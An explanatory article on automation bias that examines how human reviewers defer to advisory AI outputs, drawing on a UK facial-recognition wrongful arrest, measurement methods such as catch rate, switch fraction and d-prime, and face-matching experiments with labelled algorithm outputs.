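# Whether people defer to advisory AI outputs when the final decision is theirs

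## What makes an AI output advisory

An automated system's answer, score or ranking is advisory if it has no effect until a person adopts it. Hospitals, courts, armed forces, welfare agencies and police forces use such outputs. For example, a program may mark a suspicious patch on a scan for a radiologist to diagnose, or score a defendant's risk of reoffending for a judge who decides on release. The reviewer is the person who sees the output and makes the final decision. Since the 1990s, psychologists have studied how far reviewers follow these outputs, including wrong ones. Their results matter because the institutions that run the systems usually rely on the reviewer to stop mistakes.

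### From a camera image to an arrest

On 8 January 2026, police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer who lives in Southampton, for a burglary 100 miles away in Milton Keynes, a city he had never visited. This account comes from Doughty Street Chambers' *Automated facial recognition software*, a notice from the barristers acting for him.

Thames Valley Police ran footage of the suspect through the face search of the Police National Database, which lets UK forces search about 19 million custody photographs. Wilding and Booth report in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* that the database held Choudhury's photograph only because officers had wrongly arrested him in 2021, after someone attacked him on a night out. They released him without further action, but his photograph stayed in the database.

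According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, the software's part is to find the face in the image, convert its features into a numerical template, and compare that template with those in the database. Each comparison yields a similarity score, and the search returns the most similar faces.

The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the algorithm describes a procedure in which a trained operator looks at the returned images. If the operator confirms a match, an investigating officer reviews the image again and weighs it with the other evidence. Both must treat the result as intelligence, meaning a lead to follow up, and look for corroboration before anyone acts on it.

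Thames Valley Police asked the Hampshire force to make the arrest. Officers handcuffed Choudhury at home and held him for nearly ten hours, although he offered evidence of work meetings in Southampton on the day of the burglary. He says the Thames Valley officers who came to interview him already knew from the footage and his picture that they had the wrong man.

Choudhury's solicitor argues in *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested* (Gould, 2026) that officers treated the match as settled and ignored the distance, his client's clean record and the four years that had passed since the photograph was taken. Thames Valley Police deny that the arrest was unlawful, and a spokesperson told Wilding and Booth that it rested on the officers' "own visual assessment" after the match. The force had also conceded to Choudhury that bias in the technology may have played a part.

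These accounts are easier to reconcile than they seem. An officer can compare two photographs and sincerely conclude that they show the same man, yet reach that conclusion because a computer has already matched them. A single case can't show whether this happened, because we can't tell from it what the officer would have concluded from the same photographs without hearing of a match.

### Scores, thresholds and candidate lists

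A similarity score of 0.9 means that the algorithm rates two images as more alike than a pair that scores 0.8, and a different algorithm may use the scale differently. The score is easy to misread as a 90% chance that the two images show the same person.

In one-to-one matching, the software compares two images to decide whether they show the same person, as at an automated passport gate. Whoever runs the system picks a threshold score, and any pair scoring above it counts as a match. A database search compares one image with every stored face and returns a list of candidates, usually in order of score. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a test of the algorithm behind the police database, describes two settings for this list, the maximum number of candidates and the threshold score a face must reach to appear. Without a threshold, the list fills up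 however weak the resemblance, even when the person in the image has no photograph in the database.

The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for people whose photographs were among some 180,000 in its test database. With no threshold, the top candidate was the right person in 3,510 of them. With a threshold of 0.9, 91.9% of the searches still returned the right person. The laboratory also ran 3,914 searches for people who were not in the database, so any candidate would have been wrong. At a threshold of 0.9, none of these searches returned a candidate.

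At a threshold of 0.8, wrong candidates did appear, in 0.04% of searches for absent White subjects, 4.0% for absent Asian subjects and 5.5% for absent Black subjects. The figure for Black women was 9.9%.

These rates don't transfer directly to police work. The laboratory's photographs were mostly good, while an investigator may have only a blurred still. Database size also matters, because each added face increases the chance that a stranger in the database will look like the suspect. About 16 million images in the police database are searchable by face, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint Assurance Review of the use of retrospective facial search technologies* (2025).

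The threshold also determines how much work reaches the reviewer. In 2024, after learning of the uneven error rates, the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, cite council documents showing that the share of searches producing a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the council soon reversed the change. UK police run around 25,000 of these searches a month, so the drop would mean that operators had potential matches to examine from roughly 3,500 searches a month instead of 14,000. The Home Office and the council have refused to disclose the current threshold.

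A lower threshold therefore shifts the sorting from the software to the operator, who gets more candidates and a larger share of wrong ones. Some of the wrong ones are easy to dismiss. For example, the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner says the software might pair an older, bald white man with a young Black woman with a full head of hair, because the measured distances between their features happen to agree. But a search also returns the strangers who look most like the suspect, and telling them from the suspect is harder than telling apart two people chosen at random.

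### Deference and the errors around it

Deference here means forming or changing a decision because of the system's output, whether or not the output is right. Deferring will usually improve decisions if the system is right more often than the reviewer and the reviewer has no further information.

Automation bias is narrower than deference. It means giving an automated output more weight than its reliability and the other available evidence justify. Showing it requires knowing how reliable the output was and what other evidence the reviewer had. Agreement between a person and a machine doesn't prove bias or deference, since they may have reached the same answer independently.

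Automation bias can lead to two kinds of mistake. A commission error is acting on a wrong output, as when an operator confirms a candidate who only resembles the suspect. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when an investigator takes an empty list from a face search as proof that the suspect has no police photograph. At the 0.9 threshold in the laboratory's test, that inference would have been wrong in about 8 of every 100 searches for people who were in the database.

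Reviewers can also under-rely on a system by overruling outputs that were correct, as when an operator rejects a correct match because the man has since grown a beard. A remedy that only makes reviewers more suspicious may replace commission errors with under-reliance, so it can't be judged only by how often they disagree with the system.

The idea of automation bias came from aviation research. In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied how pilots used automated aids in the cockpit, and described a tendency to rely on the aid's cues instead of searching for information oneself. The distinction between commission and omission errors comes from the same research. Skitka later extended this work to the effect of holding people accountable for their decisions.

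Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, connected automation bias with complacency, the poor monitoring of a system that seems to be working, and traced both to attention. People with several things to do pay less attention to the part the machine appears to be handling, and this is true of experts as well as novices. On this account, a reviewer may look at contrary evidence without taking it in, so a log showing that someone opened a file is weak evidence that they checked it.

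### Why institutions keep a person in charge

Institutions give several reasons for leaving the decision to a person, often together. Each reason implies a different test of whether the arrangement works.

The most familiar reason for leaving the final decision to a person is to catch errors. The Home Office holds that visual checks by an operator and an investigator reduce the risk of police investigating the wrong person. The natural test is to measure what share of wrong outputs reviewers reject, and how many correct ones they reject as well. For police face searches, the published evidence on this is thin. The National Physical Laboratory tested the algorithm alone and excluded the operators' contribution from its scope. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner found that Police Scotland collected no data on how accurate the matches were or how often they were false. The Home Office may well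 be right that the checks help, but neither source shows by how much.

A person can also handle exceptions, which are cases that depend on information the system lacks. A face algorithm compares faces and has no information about where a man lives or whether he was in a meeting that day. The test in these cases is whether reviewers look beyond the output and act on what they find. Average accuracy is a poor measure of this because such cases may be rare. Re-examining the image more carefully doesn't help much, because the relevant evidence may lie elsewhere. The evidence in Choudhury's favour included his address and his work diary, which an officer could not have found by studying the two faces.

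Legal responsibility is a separate matter. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner links human verification to accountability, meaning that somebody must answer for the decision. This requires an identifiable person who had the authority to decide and can give reasons that a court or a complainant can examine. A reviewer might meet that standard without catching any errors. Thames Valley Police's statement about the officers' own assessment is an argument of this type, since it attributes the decision to the officers, regardless of how good they were at recognising faces.

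A human check can also support legitimacy, the public's acceptance that the authority is using its power properly. In *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, a press release from HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, the inspector Kathryn Stone includes human judgment among the safeguards that forces must be able to demonstrate to keep public support. Because legitimacy depends partly on what people believe, a check that achieves little may reassure the public for years, until newspapers report a case like Choudhury's.

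It helps to identify which of these reasons an institution is relying on. If a study found that reviewers almost never reject a wrong match, it would seriously weaken the claim that they catch errors but leave the claim about legal responsibility largely unaffected. An agency that responds to such a study by pointing out that an officer signs every decision has not addressed whether officers catch errors.

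### Advisory on paper and in practice

An output can be advisory in a written policy, in the instructions the reviewer reads, or in what the reviewer can actually do. The policy doesn't guarantee the other two, though people often talk as if it did.

The Home Office is replacing the current algorithm for British face searches. A second Home Office *Summary* (2025), on tests of the replacement, promises that operators "will make their own decisions based on the suggestions". This makes the output officially advisory, but it cannot show how operators will behave.

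Operators and investigators may never read the policy. They work from training, guidance and on-screen text, which can omit important information. In Scotland, database users must complete two days of training, yet the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner found that the guidance covered neither the limitations of face search nor the risk of automation bias. Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* reports that about a third of officers surveyed across the UK were wrong or unsure about the fact that a match does not meet the legal requirement for identification evidence.

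Even a well-instructed reviewer needs enough time to form a view on each case, which is harder when a lower threshold flags more cases for review. The reviewer also needs information besides the output itself. An operator who sees only two faces and a score, for example, cannot check an alibi. Finally, the reviewer needs the authority to overrule the output without a superior's permission or a penalty for slowing things down.

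Choudhury's account of his detention suggests how the authority to overrule a match can be missing in practice. He says that he asked officers at the Hampshire station whether the image looked anything like him, and that they laughed. He still remained in custody until 2am. Hampshire had arrested him at another force's request. If his account is right, officers who could see the mistake either could not correct it or did not think it was their job to do so. The written policy treated the match as only an investigative lead, but this made no difference to him during those hours.

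## How to measure whether a reviewer defers

Suppose a face matching system gives 1,000 answers, 20 of them wrong, and two reviewers, Anna and Ben, each check them all. Both agree with the system 985 times and overrule it 15 times. Anna overrules 10 of the system's errors and 5 of its correct answers. Ben overrules 15 correct answers and none of the errors. A manager who sees only how often each reviewer agrees with the system can't tell them apart.

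| Measure | Formula | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | outputs accepted ÷ all outputs | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Override rate | outputs rejected ÷ all outputs | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Catch rate | wrong outputs rejected ÷ wrong outputs | 10/20 = 50% | 0/20 = 0% |
| Wrongful override rate | correct outputs rejected ÷ correct outputs | 5/980 = 0.5% | 15/980 = 1.5% |
| Mistakes left at the end | errors missed + correct outputs rejected | 10 + 5 = 15 | 20 + 15 = 35 |

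The last row assumes a yes-or-no decision, where rejecting a wrong answer always gives the right one. The system alone would have made 20 mistakes, and so would a reviewer who approved everything unread. Anna made fewer mistakes than that, and Ben made more.

A reviewer reduces the number of mistakes only if

catch rate × share of outputs that are wrong > wrongful override rate × share that are correct.

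If a system makes 20 errors in 1,000 outputs (2%) and a reviewer catches half of them, the reviewer reduces the total number of errors only by wrongly overruling fewer than 10 of the 980 correct outputs, or about 1%. This condition is harder to meet when the system is more accurate. It also assumes that missing an error and overruling a correct output are equally bad, which often isn't true. An institution that thinks confirming the wrong suspect is ten times as bad as losing a good lead should accept up to 100 wrongful overrides to catch 10 errors.

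Override rates on their own are just as ambiguous. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026), a paper on clinical decision support, cites a systematic review in which clinicians overrode 46% to 96% of medication alerts, depending on the study. Overrides are usually attributed to poor alerts or to clinicians being tired of them, but the paper argues that they instead record what clinicians know about their patients. Either explanation could be true in a given hospital, and to find out, someone has to establish which alerts were right.

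Scores that combine trials with right and wrong advice can also mislead. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that adding explanations to the advice raised a score for "appropriate reliance" by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7% of the time) than without them (40.0%). The improvement came from trials on which the advice was right, so it is not evidence that explanations help people catch errors.

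Measuring deference requires some evidence of what the reviewer would have decided without the output, which the catch rate doesn't provide. Anna might have misjudged the same 10 pairs of faces without seeing the system's answers, because those faces are hard to tell apart. In that case the outputs didn't make her less accurate. But if she would have got 16 of the 20 right by herself, seeing the outputs led her to get 6 more wrong.

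### Recording a first answer

One way to get this evidence is to ask for a decision before showing the output, and then let the person revise it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of how people use AI advice and found this two-step procedure in 20 of them. It allows a simple measure, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines as follows:

switch fraction = decisions changed to match the system ÷ decisions on which the first answer differed from the system's.

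The denominator leaves out cases where the person already agreed with the system, because following the system and ignoring it would produce the same answer. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) apply this restriction in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, where they define reliance as the probability that a person chooses the system's answer given that it differs from their own.

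The switch fraction still mixes good switches with bad ones. In a yes-or-no decision exactly one party to a disagreement is right, so researchers can split the cases:

relative AI reliance = wrong first answers changed to the system's correct one ÷ all disagreements in which the system was right

relative self-reliance = correct first answers kept ÷ all disagreements in which the system was wrong.

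Relative self-reliance resembles the catch rate, but it covers only the system errors that the person had avoided in their first answer, before seeing the advice. Many studies instead count every accepted error as over-reliance. According to Raees and Papangelis, that includes cases where the person had already given the same wrong answer. The advice may have made such a person more confident, but it didn't change the decision.

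Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, applied the split to 10 datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions on topics such as skin lesions, deepfake videos and the risk of rearrest. The AI systems were right 77% of the time. When people disagreed with correct advice, they adopted it in only 34% of cases. When they disagreed with wrong advice, they kept their own correct answer in 80% of cases. A single overall switch fraction, roughly 29%, would not show that these people lost far more by ignoring good advice than by accepting bad advice.

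Many advisory outputs are numbers, such as a risk score or an estimated dose, and people can move part of the way towards a number. The usual measure is then

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

*Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* gives an example in which someone estimates the flight distance between two cities at 400 km, is advised that it is 500 km, and settles on 450 km. They moved 50 km of the 100 km toward the advice, so the weight of advice is 50 ÷ 100, or 0.5. A value of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully. Researchers commonly record a 1 when someone occasionally overshoots the advice.

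Studies typically report a mean of about 0.3, according to *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, which also warns that the mean can hide a mixture of strategies. The mean would be 0.3 if everyone moved 30% of the way, or if three people in ten copied the advice and seven ignored it. An agency worried about rubber-stamping needs to know which happened, so it should look at the spread of values as well as the mean. The measure also doesn't show whether the advice deserved the weight people gave it.

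### The person alone and the system alone

Even a reviewer who rarely switches to a wrong answer may add little to the system. To find out what the combination achieves, a study has to test the person and the system separately as well:

gain over the person = team accuracy − accuracy of the person alone

gain over the better of the two = team accuracy − whichever is higher, the person's accuracy alone or the system's.

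*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis, calls a positive result on the first formula human augmentation and a positive result on the second human-AI synergy. On average, it found augmentation but no synergy. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the same pattern in newer experiments with generative AI. Across 1,955 comparisons, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 of the comparisons also tested the AI alone, and in those, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35 standard deviations.

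AI agents did the searching and data extraction for the newer analysis, with only small human audits, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain. But it seems clear that most of these experiments could not have shown whether the person was making the AI's answers worse. A vendor can truthfully report that its system makes radiologists more accurate even if radiologists using the system are less accurate than the system alone.

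A shortfall of this kind has two possible causes, and Guo and colleagues calculate how much each contributes. They first work out the best expected score anyone could reach by choosing, case by case, between their own answer and the system's. They then work out the best score for someone who follows the system as often as the participants did, but chooses the best cases in which to follow it. The gap between these two scores is the loss from following the system too often or too seldom. The gap between the second score and the participants' actual score is the loss from following it in the wrong cases.

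Telling people how accurate the system is might help those who misjudge its overall reliability, but it won't help much if they already follow it about as often as they should and can't tell its good answers from its bad ones.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory makes a similar separation using only two rates. In face matching, it assumes that each pair of photographs gives the viewer an impression of similarity that varies in strength. Pairs showing the same person give stronger impressions on average than pairs showing different people, but the two ranges overlap because some strangers look alike and some people look different in photographs taken on different days. The viewer says "match" whenever the impression is stronger than some internal cut-off.

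Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is how far apart the two ranges are for that viewer. The criterion, c, is where the viewer puts the cut-off. Researchers estimate both from the hit rate, which is the share of true matches that the viewer calls a match, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of non-matches that the viewer calls a match:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

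c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)].

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Someone with 84% hits and 16% false alarms has a d′ of about 2 and a criterion of 0. Someone who guesses has equal hit and false-alarm rates, so their d′ is 0. Someone with a positive criterion is reluctant to say "match", and someone with a negative one is ready to say it. The formulas assume that both ranges are bell-shaped and equally wide.

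If a viewer lowers the criterion for saying yes, hits and false alarms both rise. A police force that saw only the extra hits might mistake its operators' greater willingness to say yes for greater skill at recognising faces.

Berger and colleagues instead use the same formulas to measure how well people tell correct advice from wrong advice. A hit means accepting correct advice, and a false alarm means accepting wrong advice. The average hit rate of 34% and false alarm rate of 20% give a d′ of about 0.43 and a criterion of about 0.63, so these people were poor at telling good advice from bad and reluctant to accept either. In the face matching experiment below, d′ measures how well people judge the faces, not the advice.

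### An experiment with labelled faces

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, examined how an earlier verdict affects a person comparing two faces. Over five days in May 2019, they gave 376 paid volunteers in Maryland a paper test with 12 pairs of photographs, half showing the same person and half showing different people. They had used a commercial algorithm to pick difficult pairs. Volunteers answered with no time limit, on a seven-point scale from −3 ("absolutely certain these are different people") through 0 ("not sure") to 3 ("absolutely certain this is the same person").

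One group saw only the pairs of faces. A second group also saw a coloured label on each pair, "same person" or "different people", which the researchers said was a computer's decision. A third group saw the same labels, but the researchers said they were a human's decisions. Each labelled test had two versions, so every pair had the right label for half of the volunteers and the wrong label for the other half. The instructions asked everyone for their own judgement, so the labels were only advisory. The researchers excluded 33 volunteers who failed a check of attention and understanding that used two additional pairs of celebrity photographs.

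To calculate hits and false alarms, Howard and colleagues counted any answer of 1 or more as "same person". "Not sure" therefore counted as "different". For pairs labelled "same person", the hit rate was 72% and the false-alarm rate 25%. The z values are 0.583 and −0.674, which gives

d′ = 0.583 + 0.674 = 1.26 and c = −½ × (0.583 − 0.674) = 0.05.

For pairs labelled "different people", the rates were 66% and 17%, with z values of 0.412 and −0.954:

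d′ = 0.412 + 0.954 = 1.37 and c = −½ × (0.412 − 0.954) = 0.27.

The published values differ slightly because the researchers worked from unrounded rates.

| Label on the pair | Hits | False alarms | Published d′ (95% interval) | Published criterion (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 (1.24 to 1.55) | 0.16 (0.07 to 0.26) |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 (1.09 to 1.38) | 0.05 (−0.03 to 0.13) |
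| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 (1.23 to 1.53) | 0.27 (0.19 to 0.36) |

The labels moved the criterion by 0.22, and the intervals for the two labels don't overlap. Volunteers needed less resemblance to answer "same" when the label was "same person". The intervals for d′ do overlap, so the experiment found no measurable change in how well people told the faces apart. There may still have been a change, and d′ was a little lower with "same person" labels than in the other conditions. But a second measure of sensitivity, which uses all the points on the answer scale instead of a single cut-off, varied by less than 0.02 between conditions, so a large loss of sensitivity looks unlikely.

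Fysh and Bindemann had earlier found that labels sway face matching, and they suspected that labels draw attention away from the faces. If so, sensitivity should have fallen. Howard and colleagues conclude that labels influence people later, when they decide how to interpret the resemblance they see. If they are right, telling reviewers to look harder at the photographs may do little, because reviewers were already looking at them.

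Labels attributed to a human influenced the volunteers about as much as labels attributed to a computer. Switching the label from "different" to "same" raised false alarms by 8.7 percentage points in the computer group and 8.3 in the human group, and raised hits by 5.8 points in the computer group and 5.2 in the human group. Yet 18% of the volunteers who were asked said they distrusted other people to identify a person, while 8% said they distrusted computers to do so. So at least part of what looks like automation bias here may be a general tendency to go along with an answer that someone or something has already given. If so, an investigating officer who knows that an operator has confirmed a match is influenced in much the same way as the operator who saw the computer's result.

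The equality may not hold for other tasks. In *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, participants estimated how many people were in a photograph, with advice supposedly from an algorithm or the average guess of 5,000 people. As the task got harder, they relied more on the algorithm.

Overall accuracy hardly changed in the face experiment, at 75% without labels, 73% with "same" labels and 75% with "different" labels. This doesn't show that the labels were harmless, because they were right half of the time and their good and bad effects largely cancelled out. The published rates imply that right labels raised accuracy from about 75.5% to about 77.5%, while wrong labels lowered it to about 70.5%.

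Howard and colleagues say that labels shifted responses by a "full step" along the scale, but they also report that the average rating moved by only 0.39 of a point. Both figures can be correct. The 0.39 is the difference in mean rating between the two labels, averaged over the 12 pairs, and it could arise if about four in ten individual judgements moved by one point and the rest stayed the same.

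*COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022) describes a shift in the criterion as a "full step" when it is about as large as the distance between neighbouring cut-offs. The term applies to the two cut-offs in the middle of the scale, on either side of "not sure". The distance between them is short if few people choose that answer. Given the hit and false-alarm rates without labels, a shift of 0.22 would cover the distance if only about 7% of answers were "not sure". The label could therefore change an answer from "not sure" to "somewhat certain this is the same person", but it did not move the typical answer by a whole point.

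Barragan and colleagues repeated the test and found a criterion shift of 0.21 for unmasked faces, almost the same as before. That condition had only 51 people, and the shift was not statistically significant on its own.

### Test designs that mislead

Half of the labels in these experiments were wrong, which Barragan and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic, since many algorithms in use are right more than 95% of the time. The error rate matters a great deal for any forecast. If the volunteers' rates carried over to the 1,000 cases above, they would catch 14 of the 20 errors but wrongly overrule about 220 correct outputs. With a system that was nearly always right, they would probably soon overrule it less often, and might well catch fewer of its errors too.

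A realistic error rate also produces too few errors to measure a reviewer's catch rate precisely. Anna caught 10 of the 20 errors, and the 95% confidence interval around her 50% catch rate runs from about 27% to 73%. Narrowing it to between 43% and 57% would take 200 errors, or 10,000 cases at the same error rate. Testers therefore have good reason to include more errors than the system would make, but they should report the rate they used and not present the resulting accuracy as a forecast.

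The kind of errors a test includes matters as much as the number. In both face experiments, the labels were unrelated to what an algorithm would have output, and Barragan and colleagues note that a modern commercial algorithm would have classified all of their pairs correctly. Real false matches mostly involve people who look alike, and the resemblance that misled the software is also likely to mislead the reviewer. A test that attaches wrong labels at random will therefore probably overstate how many real errors reviewers would catch. Even with the simulated errors, members of the public rejected false matches less than 80% of the time.

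A catch rate is hard to interpret without an unaided baseline. The volunteers rejected about 70% of wrong labels and missed the other 30%. The group without labels was wrong about a quarter of the time, so the labels account for only about five points of that 30%, and the difficulty of the faces accounts for the rest. Workplaces rarely have this comparison because everyone sees the output on every case.

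Participants also need a reason to pay attention. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people or online crowd workers, and 7 used simulated AI systems. The review cites evidence that people follow wrong advice less when a correct answer is worth the effort of checking. If participants earn the same whether they check or not, agreeing with the system may be a sensible way to finish early, and their agreement is weak evidence of what a doctor would do with a patient. Paying for accuracy helps, but it doesn't reproduce a job in which checking one case carefully delays the next.

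A study without a comparison group needs to record a first answer, but asking for one changes the behaviour under study. It makes people examine the case before they see the output, and they may then be reluctant to change their answer. The low uptake of correct advice that Berger and colleagues found comes partly from experiments of this kind, so it may exaggerate how stubborn people are when they see the output from the start. Howard and colleagues avoided this problem by showing the labels together with the faces and varying the labels between volunteers. However, this design allowed them to measure only the average effect, not which volunteers had deferred.

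## Face matching when the system says same or different

In Howard and colleagues' experiment, following every label would have been no better than guessing. Other psychologists have tested more reliable labels, often with airport passport gates in mind. At a gate, software compares the traveller's face with the photograph stored in the passport, and a border officer watching a screen can overrule the result. One officer may supervise up to seven gates at once.

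### Labels that are right most of the time

In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, Fysh and Bindemann (2018) showed students at the University of Kent 210 pairs of photographs, each with a student ID picture and a studio portrait. Only 15 pairs showed two different people, to reflect how rare impostors are at a border. A coloured label beside each pair read "same", "different" or "unresolved". Of the labels, 60% were right, 20% were wrong and 20% were "unresolved", which left the student to decide without help. The researchers rotated the labels between students, so each pair appeared with all three labels.

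Thirty students took part in each of three experiments. In the first, the researchers warned students that some labels were wrong and told them to ignore the labels. In the second, the researchers gave the same warning but told students to check each pair carefully before answering.

| Instruction | Pair shows | Accuracy, right label | Accuracy, "unresolved" | Accuracy, wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
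| Ignore the labels | Same person | 81% | 76% | 72% |
| Ignore the labels | Different people | 69% | 63% | 61% |
| Check each pair | Same person | 85% | 74% | 66% |
| Check each pair | Different people | 70% | 69% | 48% |

The students who tried to ignore the labels didn't fully manage it. Those who tried to check them did worse on wrong labels, and accepted about half of the impostors labelled "same". This doesn't establish that "check" is a worse instruction than "ignore", because different students took part in each experiment and their accuracy on wrongly labelled pairs did not differ significantly after correction for multiple comparisons.

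In the third experiment, Fysh and Bindemann tried to build trust in the labels. They told students after each of the first 70 pairs whether their answer was correct, and they included no wrong labels until the last 70 pairs. On those last pairs, accuracy was 25 percentage points lower with wrong labels than with right ones when the photographs showed the same person, and 39 points lower when they showed different people. The second figure is less reliable because it rests on only 30 answers with wrong labels, one from each student. But accuracy on all wrongly labelled pairs combined was significantly lower than in the first experiment, which fits the idea that people check less after a long run of correct outputs.

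The experiments show that labels sway people even after a warning that some labels are wrong. Every student received that warning, so the experiments can't show how much it helped.

The students also rejected many right labels, including 30% of the correct "different" labels in the second experiment. This reduced their accuracy less than it might have, because the labels were not very good. Excluding "unresolved" labels, 75% were right, while the published rates imply that the students in the second experiment were right on about 79% of the same pairs. A reviewer who is about as good as the system can improve on it even while accepting some wrong labels and rejecting some right ones. Face recognition software is now usually much better than the average person, which makes it much harder to improve on.

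### Five experiments with a more accurate system

Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, ran five experiments with 608 people in the UK, recruited online. They preregistered their predictions and planned analyses for each one before collecting data. Every participant first judged 84 pairs of faces alone, half of them showing the same person. They then judged another 84 pairs with the computer's answer, "same" or "different", written under the question. A control group saw the word "offline" instead.

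In most of the experiments, the instructions told participants exactly how accurate the system was, that they still had to make their own decision, and that they should correct the system when they thought it was wrong. So these participants knew that the output was advisory and that catching errors was part of their task.

The outputs came from a real algorithm that had classified all 168 pairs correctly. The researchers reversed its answer on some pairs so that there would be errors to catch. In every experiment except the last, they chose the pairs whose similarity scores were closest to the threshold, because the algorithm had come closest to making a mistake on those.

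In Experiment 1a, the system was right on 82 of the 84 pairs (97.6%). The 53 participants who saw its answers improved from 75.5% accuracy alone to 83.5% with help, while the control group stayed at about 75%. On the pairs the system got wrong, their accuracy fell by about 5 percentage points when the photographs showed the same person and 15 points when they showed different people. Adjusting for small changes in the control group's accuracy on these pairs makes the falls about 10 and 12 points. These figures are rough because they come from only four pairs.

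Participants made more mistakes by overruling the system when it was right than by accepting its errors. The average participant scored 83.5%, which is about 14 mistakes in 84 pairs, whereas the system alone made 2. Even if that participant accepted both of the system's errors, the other 12 mistakes came from overruling correct outputs. On average, participants overruled at least one correct output in seven, after the researchers had truthfully told them that the system was right 97.6% of the time.

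This double failure, accepting wrong outputs and rejecting right ones, appeared in every version of the experiment with an accurate system.

| Experiment and what the researchers varied | System alone | Participants alone | Participants with the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: "same" or "different" only | 97.6% | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| 1b: similarity score shown as well | 97.6% | 76.2% | 86.6% |
| 2a: accurate system, accuracy stated | 92.9% | 76.6% | 84.0% |
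| 2a: poor system, accuracy stated | 54.8% | 73.9% | 73.6% |
| 2b: accurate system, accuracy not stated | 92.9% | 74.3% | 81.2% |
| 2b: poor system, accuracy not stated | 54.8% | 76.0% | 75.0% |
| 3: errors on pairs that people find easy | 90.5% | 75.3% | 82.9% |
| 3: errors on pairs that people find hard | 90.5% | 76.5% | 83.1% |

Experiment 1b added a similarity score between 0 and 1 to each answer, and participants knew that the system classified any score above 0.5 as a match. The two errors had scores of 0.45 and 0.55, closer to 0.5 than the score of any correct answer. Participants could have identified both errors by doubting only the answers with scores closest to 0.5. They gained slightly more than participants in Experiment 1a, but the difference was not statistically significant.

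Stating the system's accuracy made no significant difference either. In Experiment 2b, participants were told only that the system would be correct on "most" trials, and the results closely resembled those of Experiment 2a. This gives agencies little reason to expect that showing reviewers an accuracy figure will improve their decisions.

Carragher and Hancock predicted that the poor system would lower people's accuracy, but accuracy barely changed. They suggest that participants can judge roughly how good a system is by using it, perhaps because they notice its more obvious errors. That may be right, but the averages don't establish it. In Experiment 1a, a correct output raised accuracy on a pair by about 9 points and a wrong one lowered it by about 10. If the poor system had swayed people just as strongly, the effects of its 46 correct and 38 wrong outputs would have almost cancelled out,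 and accuracy would have risen by about 0.3 points. In Experiment 2a, accuracy fell by 0.4 points, with a margin of error of more than 2 points either way. So participants may have discounted the poor system, or they may have followed it as readily as the good one and gained about as much as they lost. They didn't copy all of its answers, since that would have left them at 54.8%.

Experiment 3 tested whether people would catch the system's obvious errors. Fysh and Bindemann cite reports of such errors, in which passport gates accepted men as women. One group worked with a system whose eight errors all fell on easy pairs, which 89% to 99% of people had judged correctly without help. Anyone who overruled those eight outputs and accepted the rest would have scored 100%, and the researchers predicted that this group would beat the system. The group scored 82.9%, below the system's 90.5% and no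 better than a second group whose system made its errors on hard pairs. Wrong outputs lowered accuracy on both kinds of pairs, though less on easy ones.

### Trust and the people who beat the system

These averages don't show whether some people do the job well. Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, tested 160 people in the United States on a different set of faces. Each person judged 40 pairs alone and 40 with a system that was right on 38 of them (95%). Accuracy rose from 82.2% alone to 91.3% with the system, again below the system's own 95%.

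Before the second half, the researchers asked participants whether they trusted the system to help them. The 130 who said yes improved by a median of 10 points, and the 30 who said no by about 6. But those who trusted the system were worse at catching its errors. On the pairs the system got wrong, both groups were about 78% accurate when they saw no output. When they saw the wrong output, accuracy fell to 53% among those who trusted the system and 67% among those who didn't.

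Across both groups, the average participant caught 1.1 of the system's 2 errors (56%). The overall accuracy of 91.3% implies that the same participant also overruled about 2.6 of the system's 38 correct outputs (7%), and so made more mistakes than the system did alone.

Participants seem to have expected this. When asked how accurate they would be with help from a system that was right 95% of the time, they predicted 81.5% on average. Only 12 of the 160 expected to do better than the system. It is unclear why so many expected to do worse than they could by always agreeing with it. They may have disregarded the 95% figure when they imagined judging the faces themselves.

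Thirty-seven participants scored higher than the system's 95%, and 15 of them got every pair right. Another 37 equalled the system's score. Eight of these accepted every output, while another eight caught both of the system's errors but overruled two correct outputs.

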